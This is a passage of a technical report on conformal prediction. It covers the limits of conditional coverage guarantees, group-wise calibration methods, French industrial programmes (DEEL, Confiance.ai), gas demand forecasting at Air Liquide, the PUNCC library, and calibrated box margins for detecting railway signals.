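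$$\text{average calibration loss} < \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the square-root term is 0.034, so the average loss must be below 0.066. For hits and misses, this allows 66 misses among the calibration images, while the exact calculation allows 87 and ordinary conformal prediction allows 99. Bates and colleagues present Hoeffding's bound only as an illustration. They recommend the exact calculation for hits and misses and, for other losses, a sharper bound that accounts for how much the losses vary.

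Conformal risk control has no $\delta$. It bounds the risk only on average over calibration sets, so individual splits of the polyp data could exceed the target. Risk-controlling prediction sets limit the share of such splits to $\delta$ but are larger.

A small $\delta$ increases the reserve relatively little, because the reserve grows with the square root of a logarithm. Lowering $\delta$ from one in ten to one in a million multiplies the reserve by about 2.4. A small $\alpha$ is more demanding. Even if the team uses the largest calibration score as its threshold, coverage falls short with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the team therefore needs at least 22 examples instead of 9 when $\alpha = 0.1$, and 2,302 instead of 999 when $\alpha = 0.001$.

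These guarantees assume independent draws from one distribution, and exchangeability is not enough. Suppose a team has exactly 1,001 images, draws 1,000 at random for calibration, and treats the last as new. The images are exchangeable, and marginal coverage is 901/1,001. But the calibration set determines which image is left over, so coverage given that set is either 100% or, about one time in ten, zero. An applicant who states a $\delta$ must therefore defend a stronger assumption about the data than one who states only marginal coverage.

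### Clear weather and fog

As *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes, guarantees for a given calibration set are generally still averages over inputs. Consider a detector whose boxes contain the signal in 92% of images taken in clear weather and 52% of images taken in fog. If 5% of images are foggy, the overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.52 = 0.874 + 0.026 = 0.90.$$

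Out of 1,000 images, 950 are clear and account for 76 misses, while the 50 foggy ones account for 24. The detector therefore has 90% coverage overall but only 52% in fog. More calibration data with the same share of fog would not help. With a million such images, overall coverage would be very close to 90% and coverage in fog would stay near 52%, because the margin would still come from a list of errors that are mostly from clear images.

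The guarantee could hold even if coverage in fog were zero, provided it was about 94.7% in clear weather. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for the effect of a drug. Her intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right slightly more than 95% of the time for everybody else.

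The problem also occurs with real data. Mendil and colleagues calibrated intervals for an Australian electricity market at an error level of 10% and found that the misses clustered in certain periods. In Vovk's email experiment, the error rate averaged 2.9% for messages in which more than 5.55% of the characters were dollar signs, and 6.7% for the rest.

A driver in fog would want input-conditional coverage, the coverage for a particular input or kind of input. In its strictest form the requirement is

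$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \,\big|\, X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

In 2012, Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and then Vovk proved that this requirement is out of reach for any useful method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Their result has four premises:

1. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every single input $x$, not only on average.
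2. This holds for every possible distribution of the data.
3. It holds with a finite number of examples.
4. The input $x$ has probability zero of occurring exactly, as any particular value of a continuous quantity does.

These imply that when the answer is a number, the prediction set at almost every such $x$ is infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When the answer is a label, each label, however implausible, is in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 labels, the set would contain at least 18 of them on average.

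Vovk proves this by contradiction. Suppose a method meets the requirement but returns intervals of limited length at some input $x$ more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. We can choose a region around $x$ so small that all $n$ examples will almost certainly fall outside it. If we change the distribution only inside that region, scattering the true answers there over an enormous range, the data look the same as before. The method therefore still returns intervals of limited length in the region, but these now almost always miss the true answer. Its error rate there exceeds $\alpha$, which contradicts the requirement that it work for every distribution. The method must therefore return intervals of unlimited length at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the time.

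The fourth premise is not literally true of digital images, because there are only finitely many arrangements of pixel values. Vovk notes that an input with positive probability can get a narrow, valid interval if the data contain many examples of exactly that input. This exception doesn't help railways, because a camera on a train practically never takes the same photograph twice.

Adding assumptions about the data distribution makes more difference. Vovk cites a method that achieves the guarantee for each input by assuming a linear model with Gaussian noise. Lei and Wasserman's method keeps marginal coverage for any distribution and, if the distribution is smooth enough, approaches the guarantee for each input as the sample grows. An applicant who relies on either method must justify assumptions about images that ordinary conformal prediction does not need.

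One could instead weaken the first premise to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of images, without naming the groups. Barber and colleagues show that a crude method achieves this, which is to raise marginal coverage to 99.5%. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all images, so even if they all fall in one group containing 5% of images, they are at most a tenth of that group. The same paper proves that, for continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can give substantially shorter intervals on average, because there are so many possible groups that some contain only hard cases.

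### Coverage for groups named in advance

The alternative is to specify the groups that matter and guarantee coverage within each. Lei and Wasserman explain that the impossibility result does not apply to a group such as "images in fog", because the group has positive probability and the calibration set therefore contains repeated observations of it. The simplest method, *Mondrian conformal prediction*, divides the calibration set into non-overlapping groups and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument applies within each group, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in each. The fog margin would grow until it covered 90% of foggy images, and the clear-weather margin would shrink slightly.

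Groups can also be defined by the true label. The procedure then compares each candidate label only with calibration examples that carry the same label. In Vovk's experiment, the ordinary method had an average error rate of 3.6% on genuine email and 9.1% on spam. Using a separate threshold for each label changed these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%, and raised the share of messages that received both labels from 0.4% to 1.2%.

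Each threshold now rests on fewer examples. Of 1,000 calibration images, about 50 would be foggy. The fog threshold is the 46th smallest of their 50 scores, and coverage in fog follows Beta(46, 5), with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. Coverage has about a one in nine chance of being below 85%. To state 90% coverage with 90% confidence, the team would need to use the 49th score, so the margin would depend on the second-worst error. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 examples. If the team collects images at random, it would need about 2,000 to get 100 in fog. It could also film specifically in fog, since the guarantee for a group only requires the examples within that group to be exchangeable.

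Finer divisions soon leave too few images in each group. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, night, rain, tunnel and curve, produce 32 combinations, with an average of 31 images each. Any combination with fewer than nine images gets an infinite margin at the 90% level. The system must also identify each image's group during operation. If a fog classifier sorts the images, the guarantee applies to those it labels as foggy, which may not be the same as those taken in fog.

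Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow the groups to overlap, so that an image can count under both fog and night without needing a group for the combination. They start by rewriting coverage at every input as a condition on weighted averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{n+1})\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

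The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the prediction set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. If the condition has to hold only for constant $f$, it reduces to marginal coverage. If $f$ may also be 1 in fog and 0 elsewhere, the condition also requires the right coverage in fog. Engineers choose a family of functions between the constant functions and all functions.

In place of one threshold, the method fits a threshold that depends on the image, such as a basic amount plus an addition for fog and another for night. It includes the new example in this fit with a trial score, and keeps a candidate answer if its score is no higher than the threshold fitted with it. The new example thus gets the same treatment as the calibration examples, as in full conformal prediction. For independent draws and continuous scores, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

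$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \,\big|\, X_{n+1} \in G\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(X_{n+1} \in G)}.$$

The last term shows how much data the method needs. With 1,000 images, five groups and fog in 5% of images, it is 5/50.05, or almost 0.1, so coverage in fog could be anywhere from 90% to nearly 100%. The lower limit holds, but the fog boxes may be much larger than necessary. With 10,000 images, the upper limit falls to 91%. If a family has more adjustable quantities than there are calibration examples, the method returns every possible answer unless a penalty restrains the fit. With the penalty, the method no longer guarantees exact coverage for every function in the family.

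Gibbs and colleagues do not bound the effect of an unlucky calibration set, so their guarantee for fog is still an average over calibration sets. In their simulations, their method's coverage stayed close to the target. A simpler method that leaves the new example out of the fit has such a bound, under extra assumptions, but in the same simulations its coverage fell noticeably below the target when there was one group for every 10 or 20 examples.

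Paoletti also describes *localised* conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input and aims for coverage around that input. For images, someone must decide what "near" means. Comparing pixels may miss relevant similarities, since two photographs taken in fog can differ in almost every pixel.

### Why the size of a set is not a probability of error

The size of a prediction set is not a reliable guide to the chance of an error on that input, even though methods with adaptive scores return larger sets for harder inputs. With the absolute error as score, every interval has the same width, so the width cannot show which inputs are riskier. For adaptive scores, suppose a classifier of signals with four possible labels returns one label for 90% of images and three labels for the other 10%. Overall coverage is 90% if the single labels are right 89% of the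 time and the larger sets contain the truth 99% of the time, in which case the larger sets are wrong less often. Coverage is also 90% if those rates are 92% and 72%, and then the larger sets are wrong more often than the single labels.

A prediction set's size is the number of answers that scored below the threshold, which is calculated from the errors on all the calibration images together. The marginal guarantee does not specify how often sets of each size contain the true answer, but test data can show this.

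Even when a method has 90% coverage at every input, the probability that a particular set is right can differ from 90%. Vovk describes a trivial method that, whatever the input, returns all possible answers with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. It has exactly 90% coverage at every $x$ and needs no data. But the full set always contains the truth and the empty set never does, so anyone who sees the output knows whether it is right. Ordinary conformal methods can also produce empty sets. When Vovk used a single threshold in the email experiment, about 1% of messages received an empty set, which was certain to be wrong even though the stated error level was 5%.

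## How DEEL and Confiance.ai adopted conformal prediction

The engineers who brought conformal prediction into French industry chose it for practical reasons, knowing that it guarantees coverage only on average. *Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction* (Mendil, Mossina and colleagues, 2022) states the same limitation for the intervals they built for the gas supplier Air Liquide.

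Air Liquide already had a forecasting model, and split conformal prediction could add a margin to its output without retraining it. In the slides for their conference talk, Mendil and colleagues list this as an advantage and call the method's relevance to black-box models a substantial asset in industry. A company that buys a model may have neither the training data nor the code, but it can still run the model on a thousand labelled examples of its own and record the errors. Because the method is distribution-free, it also suits irregular demand, such as when a factory orders almost no gas for weeks and then a great deal.

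### DEEL and its white paper

IRT Saint Exupéry traces DEEL to September 2017. The Québec aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and data institute IVADO joined in March 2018. Work began in France on 28 September 2018 and in Québec on 15 May 2019. The Québec partners held their public launch in September 2020. *AI at the heart of aircraft* (Institute Intelligence and Data, 2020) puts the budget at 7.5 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. The launch date may be why IRT Saint Exupéry (2022), announcing a later cooperation agreement, dates the start of the Québec work to 2020.

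The first phase of DEEL ran until 2023 on a budget of €30 million and was followed by a second. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the first phase had 27 partners, 15 of them industrial, and produced more than 80 publications, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners. Uncertainty quantification is one of DEEL's five research themes, alongside explainability, bias, reinforcement learning and the detection of inputs unlike the training data.

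DEEL's certification working group issued the final version of its white paper in March 2021. The reviewers included a member of EASA, but their reviews did not bind them or their employers. Delseny and colleagues group the difficulties of certifying machine learning into seven main challenges. Under the first, probabilistic assessment, they distinguish uncertainty *quantification*, which estimates how uncertain a single output is, from uncertainty *propagation*, which combines several uncertain outputs into a statement about the world. Conformal prediction quantifies uncertainty, so an assessor who accepts a 90% bound on a signal detector's boxes still needs another way to work out what happens when the next stage of the system also makes errors.

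The white paper discusses conformal prediction only briefly. Delseny and colleagues compare it to calibrating an instrument, which also requires a separate set of measurements, and list the fact that it needs no retraining as an advantage. They describe it as suitable for any model that outputs a probability distribution, but it can also use the absolute error, which requires only a predicted number. In the same chapter, they argue that strict bounds on safety-related quantities are generally intractable, and that a guarantee that holds with high probability may be easier to prove and good enough for certain properties.

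They also left open the problem that the losses engineers commonly use in training treat all misclassifications alike, whatever their effect on safety. For a car, Delseny and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection, which could cause needless hard braking, as only major. Ordinary conformal prediction has the same weakness. Conformal risk control, published the following year, lets engineers weight errors by the harm they do. But when a detector reports more possible pedestrians, it misses fewer real ones and causes more needless braking. A loss that includes both kinds of harm can therefore rise as the prediction set grows, and the basic guarantee of conformal risk control then no longer applies.

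A harder problem was estimating error rates in operation from error rates on a dataset. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no solution existed. If a pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in a million on a dataset of a million samples, its makers can claim the same rate on the road only by assuming something about how close the two rates are. Conformal prediction solves this problem only if the new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, so engineers must still argue that data from the road resemble the calibration data.

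### Confiance.ai and its successor

Confiance.ai was a larger programme with a more industrial purpose. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reports a budget of €45 million over four years and describes the aim as industrialising AI in critical products and services. The research institute IRT SystemX led the programme, whose core group had nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations (CEA, Inria, IRT SystemX and IRT Saint Exupéry). In their slides, Mendil and colleagues list uncertainty quantification as one of the programme's main subjects, alongside explainability and robustness.

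The two programmes shared people as well as an institute. In the gas study, Mouhcine Mendil and Luca Mossina listed both IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX as their employers. They carried out that study within Confiance.ai and later published, with DEEL's support, the software they had written for it.

Confiance.ai has since ended. In his slides *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (2025), Fabien Mangeant, the programme's former president and Air Liquide's chief data and AI officer, credits it with 13 industrial use cases, more than 50 software components, over 130 guides and methods, and 85 scientific publications. PUNCC is one of the tools he highlights from the Confiance.ai catalogue. He also introduces the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that continues this work by offering companies open-source methods and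 tools for building trustworthy AI systems that comply with regulations.

### Forecasting gas demand at Air Liquide

Air Liquide produces industrial gases at several sites in France and has to deliver them before its customers run out. Its dispatchers estimate future demand from experience, and the company has developed forecasting models to help them. Producing too much wastes energy and gas, and producing too little can leave customers without supply. The dispatchers needed a reliable minimum and maximum around each forecast, close enough together to be useful for planning.

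The company supplied seven years of data, disguised to protect its customers because the other members of Confiance.ai would also have access. The data contain 29 series, one for each combination of production source, product and customer. Each series has about 350 weekly totals, for around 10,000 observations in all. A single model forecasts the next week of every series from registered orders, holidays and the last four weeks of deliveries.

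Mendil and colleagues tried four forecasters. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicts only an expected value. The other three can produce an interval without a conformal step, because gradient boosting and quantile random forests predict a low and a high quantile, and another kind of random forest predicts a mean and a variance.

Mendil and colleagues then applied five conformal procedures. Three were versions of split conformal prediction, using the absolute error, the locally scaled error, and conformalized quantile regression. The fourth was EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which is designed for time series. It trains many models on random resamples of the data and measures the error on each example using only the models that did not train on it, so it needs no separate calibration set. As new results arrive, it replaces the oldest errors with the newest. The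 fifth was their own variant, *adaptive EnbPI*, which scales the errors locally.

They built five datasets to imitate use over time, the shortest covering the first three years and the longest all seven. They tested on the last year of each dataset, and procedures that needed a calibration set used a fifth of the earlier data for it. The target coverage was 90%. The table shows averages over the five datasets ± the standard deviation between them. Widths are fractions of the full range of demand.

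| Forecaster | Conformal procedure | Average width | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Split, absolute error | 0.144 ± 0.024 | 87.9 ± 2.9 |
| XGBoost | EnbPI | 0.128 ± 0.016 | 87.8 ± 1.8 |
| Mean–variance forest | None | 0.099 ± 0.005 | 84.1 ± 2.1 |
| Mean–variance forest | Locally scaled error | 0.119 ± 0.015 | 88.0 ± 2.5 |
| Mean–variance forest | Adaptive EnbPI | 0.110 ± 0.011 | 87.5 ± 1.9 |
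| Gradient boosting | None | 0.107 ± 0.008 | 81.4 ± 3.2 |
| Gradient boosting | Conformalized quantile regression | 0.126 ± 0.013 | 88.4 ± 3.1 |
| Quantile forest | None | 0.098 ± 0.007 | 85.0 ± 1.5 |
| Quantile forest | Conformalized quantile regression | 0.124 ± 0.021 | 89.3 ± 2.4 |

Without a conformal step, the intervals were much less reliable than intended. Gradient boosting's intervals missed in 18.6% of weeks, against a target of 10%. Conformal calibration reduced the error rate to 11.6% but made the intervals 18% wider. The calibrated quantile forest came closest to the target, with intervals about a quarter wider than before calibration. Adaptive EnbPI gave intervals 24% narrower than those of XGBoost with the absolute error, for nearly the same coverage.

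None of the six conformal combinations reached 90% coverage. Some variation is normal because each calibration set is only a sample. At about 50 weeks a year, the smallest calibration set would have had about 580 observations and the largest 1,740. If the data were exchangeable, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, and the finite test years would add a little under one point. The average shortfall of around two points over five datasets is more than one would expect from this variation, and coverage also differs more between datasets than the calculation predicts. The likely reason is that customers' demand changes over the years, and Mendil and colleagues say in their slides that its distribution shifts. They had warned that time series usually violate exchangeability, so they treated 90% as a target to check by experiment.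 An assessor should do the same, since the theorem does not apply to these data.

Coverage also differed between customers. Mendil and colleagues divided the series into ten with low variance, nine with medium variance and ten with high variance. XGBoost with EnbPI, which gives every series an interval of the same width, covered about 98% of the low-variance weeks and about 75% of the high-variance ones. If the series are equally long, the overall coverage of 87.8% implies about 91% for the medium group. The interval therefore missed about one week in four for customers with irregular demand, for whom a dispatcher most needs a margin. The procedures with variable widths gave the irregular series wider intervals, which brought all three groups slightly closer to 90%.

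Mendil and colleagues recommend starting with conformalized quantile regression for time series because it is simple and effective, as long as the user tests it on in-house data.

### The PUNCC library

The gas study introduced the PUNCC library (Predictive UNcertainty Calibration and Conformalization), which the 2023 paper of the same name describes in detail. Mendil and colleagues wanted people untrained in conformal prediction to be able to use the library in a few lines of code. They also wanted researchers to be able to build new procedures from the same parts, so they divided the work between a predictor, a calibrator and a splitter.

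The *predictor* is a wrapper around the model. Machine-learning libraries use different commands to train a model and obtain its output, and the wrapper replaces them with two standard ones, *fit* and *predict*. Another version wraps a pair of models, for conformalized quantile regression and the locally scaled error. If the user declares that the model is already trained, PUNCC skips the training and needs only calibration examples. Some models require changes to the wrapper. For example, one common random-forest classifier returns only the most likely label by default, so the user has to make the wrapper return the probabilities that the conformal score requires.

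The *calibrator* contains two functions, one that computes the nonconformity score and one that turns the threshold into a prediction set. The user can replace a constant margin with a locally scaled one by changing these functions and supplying a second model that estimates the size of the errors. The *splitter* decides which examples go to training and which to calibration. It can divide them at random, rotate through groups as in CV+, or follow a division the user has already made. The last option matters in industry because an engineer may want to keep all the images from one journey together.

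PUNCC stores the calibration scores for reuse at other error levels. It can't check whether the calibration examples resemble the data the model will receive in use, so it will return a nominal 90% interval after calibration on any labelled data.

The 2023 version had eight methods. The six for regression were split conformal prediction, the locally scaled error, conformalized quantile regression, CV+, EnbPI and a weighted form of split conformal prediction, in which some calibration errors count more than others. The two for classification were adaptive prediction sets and a regularised version that penalises labels far down the classifier's ranking, which makes the prediction sets smaller. Mendil and colleagues note that EnbPI and the weighted method need additional assumptions.

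### Tests on house prices and photographs

Mendil and colleagues first tested PUNCC on a public dataset of Californian house prices, where the task is to predict the median price in an area from features such as household income and the number of rooms. They ran twenty-fold cross-validation with error levels from 10% to 90%. For every method, average coverage was within about two percentage points of the target. The widths differed much more:

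| Procedure | Underlying model | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Split, absolute error | Neural network (PyTorch) | 1.22 |
| Split, absolute error | Neural network (TensorFlow) | 1.14 |
| Conformalized quantile regression with CV+ | Gradient boosting | 0.80 |
| Locally scaled error | XGBoost and nearest neighbours | 0.62 |

Mendil and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals to procedures that adapt the width to each input. But the models also differed, and part of the gain could come from better predictions by the tree-based models. The neural networks were small, with one hidden layer of 20 units, and they had not tuned them. Only a test with the same model under each procedure could separate the two effects.

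Their experiment with photographs used ResNet-50, a pretrained image classifier. They calibrated on 2,048 images and tested on another 2,048, once with ten dissimilar kinds of object and once with ten breeds of dog. The classifier's first choice was right for 55% of the objects and 26% of the dogs. Coverage was within one percentage point of the target for the objects and within three for the dogs. But the average adaptive prediction set had 7.5 labels for the objects and 40.6 for the dogs. (A set can have more than ten labels because the classifier chooses from all the categories it learned in training.) The regularised version reduced these averages to 4.8 and 21.2, but the sets for the dogs were still too large to be of much use.

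### Misses that come in runs

The third test used elec2, a half-hourly record of electricity transfers between the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria. Demand and prices change over time, and other researchers had already found that the distribution drifts, so Mendil and colleagues did not expect the conformal guarantee to hold. They predicted the transfers with a linear model, set the error level at 10% and compared three procedures on 600 consecutive readings, or twelve and a half days.

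The baseline, ordinary split conformal prediction with the model and the margin recomputed after every new reading, covered 84% of the true values. The weighted method, which gives an error from 100 readings earlier about 37% of the weight of the latest error, covered 89%. EnbPI, with 20 models, covered 90%.

Coverage averaged 84%, or about one miss in every six readings, but the misses came in runs. Mendil and colleagues also calculated coverage over a moving window of 100 readings. For the baseline, it fell to around 60% at its lowest point, meaning that some 40 of 100 intervals failed to contain the true value over about two days. Coverage fell less for the other two procedures. The weighted method widened its intervals when errors grew, while EnbPI kept a steady width and relied on a more stable underlying model.

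Mendil and colleagues present the clusters of misses on elec2 as local undercoverage, which an average guarantee allows. The clusters could instead come from drift in the distribution, in which case the calibration errors no longer represent the new ones and even average coverage can fail. A grid operator would need to know the cause. If a recognisable condition such as high demand produces larger errors, a separate threshold for that condition would help. But if the relation between demand, price and transfers has changed, past errors under that condition may also be smaller than the new ones.

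### PUNCC in 2026 and other French work

The library has grown since the 2023 paper, and in the 2026 version of its repository Mendil and colleagues list thirteen procedures for regression, classification, object detection and anomaly detection. One addition sets a separate threshold for each true label, as in Vovk's email experiment. Another enlarges the boxes that an object detector draws, as DEEL researchers had tried on railway signals. For anomaly detection, the conformal threshold limits how often the system raises an alarm over a normal case. The current release, 0.9.3, is under the MIT licence, so companies may use and modify it freely.

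MAPIE (Model Agnostic Prediction Interval Estimator) is the other main French library. The consultancy Quantmetry started it, and Confiance.ai supported it financially. MAPIE follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, so it suits teams whose models already follow them. PUNCC also accepts scikit-learn models, but its designers gave equal attention to the neural-network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both libraries cover the standard methods for intervals and label sets. MAPIE also includes tools for risk control, which Mendil and colleagues had planned for PUNCC in 2022 but which are not among its thirteen listed procedures. PUNCC has a ready-made procedure for the boxes of an object detector. The guarantee comes from the method, so a certifier has no statistical reason to prefer a 90% guarantee from one library over the other, as long as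 both implement the same procedure correctly.

At Airbus, Ernez and colleagues (2023) applied conformal methods to speech recognition, which could help crews and controllers with air-traffic messages. Their system can return a set of candidate sentences instead of a single transcript, with a bound on the rate of wrong words.

### Trials and deployment

Most of the French evidence comes from recorded data. In the tests on gas, electricity, house prices and railway signals, researchers set aside part of an existing dataset for calibration and measured coverage on the rest. A field trial is more demanding, because the data arrive after the engineers have fixed the procedure and because people act on the intervals. In deployment, an organisation relies on the intervals in its routine work.

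Air Liquide took conformal prediction at least as far as a field trial. In their paper, Mendil and colleagues say that a first on-site test, lasting several weeks, was about to start and could lead to wider use if the results were good. In the slides for their talk on 26 August 2022, they describe field testing as under way. The slides use the term "deployed solution" for the XGBoost forecaster and list the conformal intervals under "objectives", as something to add to it.

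Later documents don't confirm whether the conformal intervals came into routine use at Air Liquide. In the 2023 PUNCC paper, Mendil and colleagues mention the Air Liquide work only as a benchmark and give no results from the site. ActuIA reports that members of Confiance.ai shared feedback from "first deployments with partners", but this refers to the whole programme, which covered much more than conformal prediction. Mangeant lists PUNCC among the programme's tools but doesn't name a product or plant that uses it. The public record therefore supports only a deployed forecaster and a field trial of the intervals at Air Liquide.

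A successful trial at Air Liquide would be useful evidence that people can work with conformal intervals, but a poor precedent for certification. The dispatchers can overrule a forecast, and they learn within a week or so whether it was right. If a train's system locates a signal incorrectly, there may be only seconds to correct the error.

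## Error margins for detected pedestrians, railway signals and runways

The rank argument requires one score for each example. A weekly forecast of gas demand is a single number, so it has a single error once the week's demand is known. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and the number of boxes varies from image to image. If there are three signals beside the track and the detector draws two boxes, it isn't obvious how to express the error as one score.

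A detector typically proposes many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score and a probability for every class of object. A filter called non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that largely duplicate a more confident one, and a confidence threshold removes the weakest of the rest. The final list can include a box around something that is not a signal (a false positive) and can lack a box for a signal that is there (a false negative). Even when a box is in the right place, each of its four sides may be off by a different amount.

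French engineers first tackled these problems for pedestrians. In *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, presented at a workshop on AI safety engineering in Munich, de Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to the location of each detected pedestrian. They worked for Thales, Renault, Continental and IRT Saint Exupéry. The railway and runway studies build on their method.

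### Which box belongs to which object

A box is an upright rectangle with four coordinates in pixels, $(x_{\min}, y_{\min}, x_{\max}, y_{\max})$. Vertical positions count downwards from the top of the image, so $y_{\min}$ is the top edge. The overlap ratio that had to reach 0.3 for railway signals is the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the predicted box $\hat b$ and the true box $b$:

$$\text{IoU}(b, \hat b) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap \hat b)}{\text{area}(b \cup \hat b)}.$$

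Engineers must match predicted boxes with the true, hand-drawn ones before they can compute errors. One way is to go through the unassigned predictions for each true box, from most to least confident, and accept the first whose IoU with that box is above the threshold. Another is to use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best overall fit. The matched predictions are true positives, and only their errors are used for calibration.

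The guarantee therefore depends on the matching rule. If the IoU threshold were 0.8 instead of 0.3, only boxes that already fitted well would enter the calibration set, so the margin would be smaller and would apply to fewer objects.

### Margins for four sides

De Grancey and colleagues score a matched box by how far each side cuts into the object:

$$r = \big(\hat x_{\min} - x_{\min},\;\; \hat y_{\min} - y_{\min},\;\; x_{\max} - \hat x_{\max},\;\; y_{\max} - \hat y_{\max}\big).$$

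A positive entry means that part of the object lies beyond that side of the predicted box, and a negative one means that the box extends past the object there. Suppose a signal occupies the box (100, 50, 120, 110) and the detector predicts (103, 48, 118, 106). The errors are 3 pixels on the left, −2 at the top, 2 on the right and 4 at the bottom. To contain the signal, the predicted box would have to grow by 3 pixels on the left, 2 on the right and 4 at the bottom.

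An *additive* margin enlarges every box by the same number of pixels. A *multiplicative* margin is a fraction of the predicted box's width or height. To calibrate it, engineers divide the horizontal errors by the predicted width and the vertical errors by the predicted height. In the example, the predicted box is 15 pixels wide and 58 tall, so the errors become 0.20, −0.03, 0.13 and 0.07. The largest error is now on the left instead of at the bottom.

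Whether additive or proportional margins work better depends on the application. De Grancey and colleagues preferred additive margins for pedestrians, because a pedestrian close to a car fills much of the image and a margin proportional to such a large box would be too big to be useful. For a distant signal only a few pixels wide, an additive margin may be larger than the signal itself.

A box contains its object only if all four sides are far enough out. If engineers calibrated each side separately at an error level of 10%, each side would fail up to 10% of the time, and the box as a whole could fail up to 40% of the time. De Grancey and colleagues therefore use a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the error level by the number of sides:

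$$P(\text{some side fails}) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{side } j \text{ fails}) \;\le\; 4 \times \frac{\alpha}{4} = \alpha.$$

With $m$ matched boxes in the calibration set, the margin for each side is the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha/4) \rceil$-th smallest of the $m$ errors on that side. For $\alpha = 0.1$, each margin must hold 97.5% of the time, which requires at least 39 matched boxes, compared with 9 for a single margin that holds 90% of the time.

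How conservative the margins are depends on whether the sides fail together. If they fail independently, the box contains the object $0.975^4 = 90.4\%$ of the time, very close to the target. But a detector that draws a box too small tends to cut the object on several sides at once. If all four sides always failed together, coverage would be 97.5% and the margins would be much larger than necessary.

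In their study of signals on 41 lines, Andéol and colleagues replaced the four scores with the largest of them:

$$r^{\max} = \max\big\{\hat x_{\min} - x_{\min},\; \hat y_{\min} - y_{\min},\; x_{\max} - \hat x_{\max},\; y_{\max} - \hat y_{\max}\big\}.$$

In the example this is 4 pixels. Adding a margin of $q$ pixels on every side captures the whole object exactly when $r^{\max} \le q$, so each box again has one score, the scores form one sorted list, and the error level needs no correction. However, all four sides get the same margin. If the detector tends to cut off the tops of signals, the errors at the top also widen the margins on the other three sides.

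A compromise is to model how the errors on the four sides vary together. In *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, Mukama (2024) does this with copulas, functions that describe how several quantities depend on each other. Mukama reports smaller regions on popular benchmarks and less sensitivity to differences in scale between the dimensions.

### Margins around railway signals

In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues first tried de Grancey's method on 1,395 images from 25 French lines. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. The candidate detectors had been trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and none had been trained on railway images. The researchers kept only the boxes labelled "traffic light". The best detector was DiffusionDet, which starts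 from random boxes and refines them in steps.

Before calibration, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their predicted boxes. This is roughly what to expect from boxes drawn to fit tightly. If each side were equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the signal, independently of the others, all four would fall outside only one time in sixteen. Coverage rose to 92.1% with additive margins and 89.4% with multiplicative margins, against a target of 90%. The multiplicative margins were 22% of the box's width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. They make the box 1.43 times as wide and 1.58 times as tall, with 2.26 times the area.

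The 41-line study has 3,414 images and 3,508 signals, and compares three detectors at the same error level of 10%. YOLOv5m is a widely used network that finds and classifies objects in a single pass. DETR uses transformer layers, and DiffusionDet is the detector from the earlier study. Andéol and colleagues first calibrated the detectors as downloaded on 1,914 images and tested them on the other 1,500. They then trained YOLOv5m and DETR further on railway images, which left 1,000 images each for calibration and testing. They tried to do the same with DiffusionDet but failed.

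They report the enlargement as a *stretch*, the average square root of the enlarged area divided by the original area. (They describe it in words as a ratio of areas, but their formula takes the root.) A stretch of 1.5 therefore means about 2.25 times the area. These are the results for additive margins:

| Detector | Stretch, Bonferroni | Coverage, Bonferroni | Stretch, maximum score | Coverage, maximum score |
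|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as downloaded | 1.45 | 95% | 1.35 | 93% |
| DETR, as downloaded | 1.96 | 100% | 1.81 | 99% |
| DiffusionDet, as downloaded | 1.88 | 96% | 1.53 | 92% |
| YOLOv5m, additional training | 1.34 | 95% | 1.33 | 94% |
| DETR, additional training | 1.69 | 96% | 1.61 | 95% |

The maximum score gave smaller boxes for every detector. For DiffusionDet, the enlarged boxes had about 2.3 times the original area instead of 3.5 times, and coverage was still above the target.

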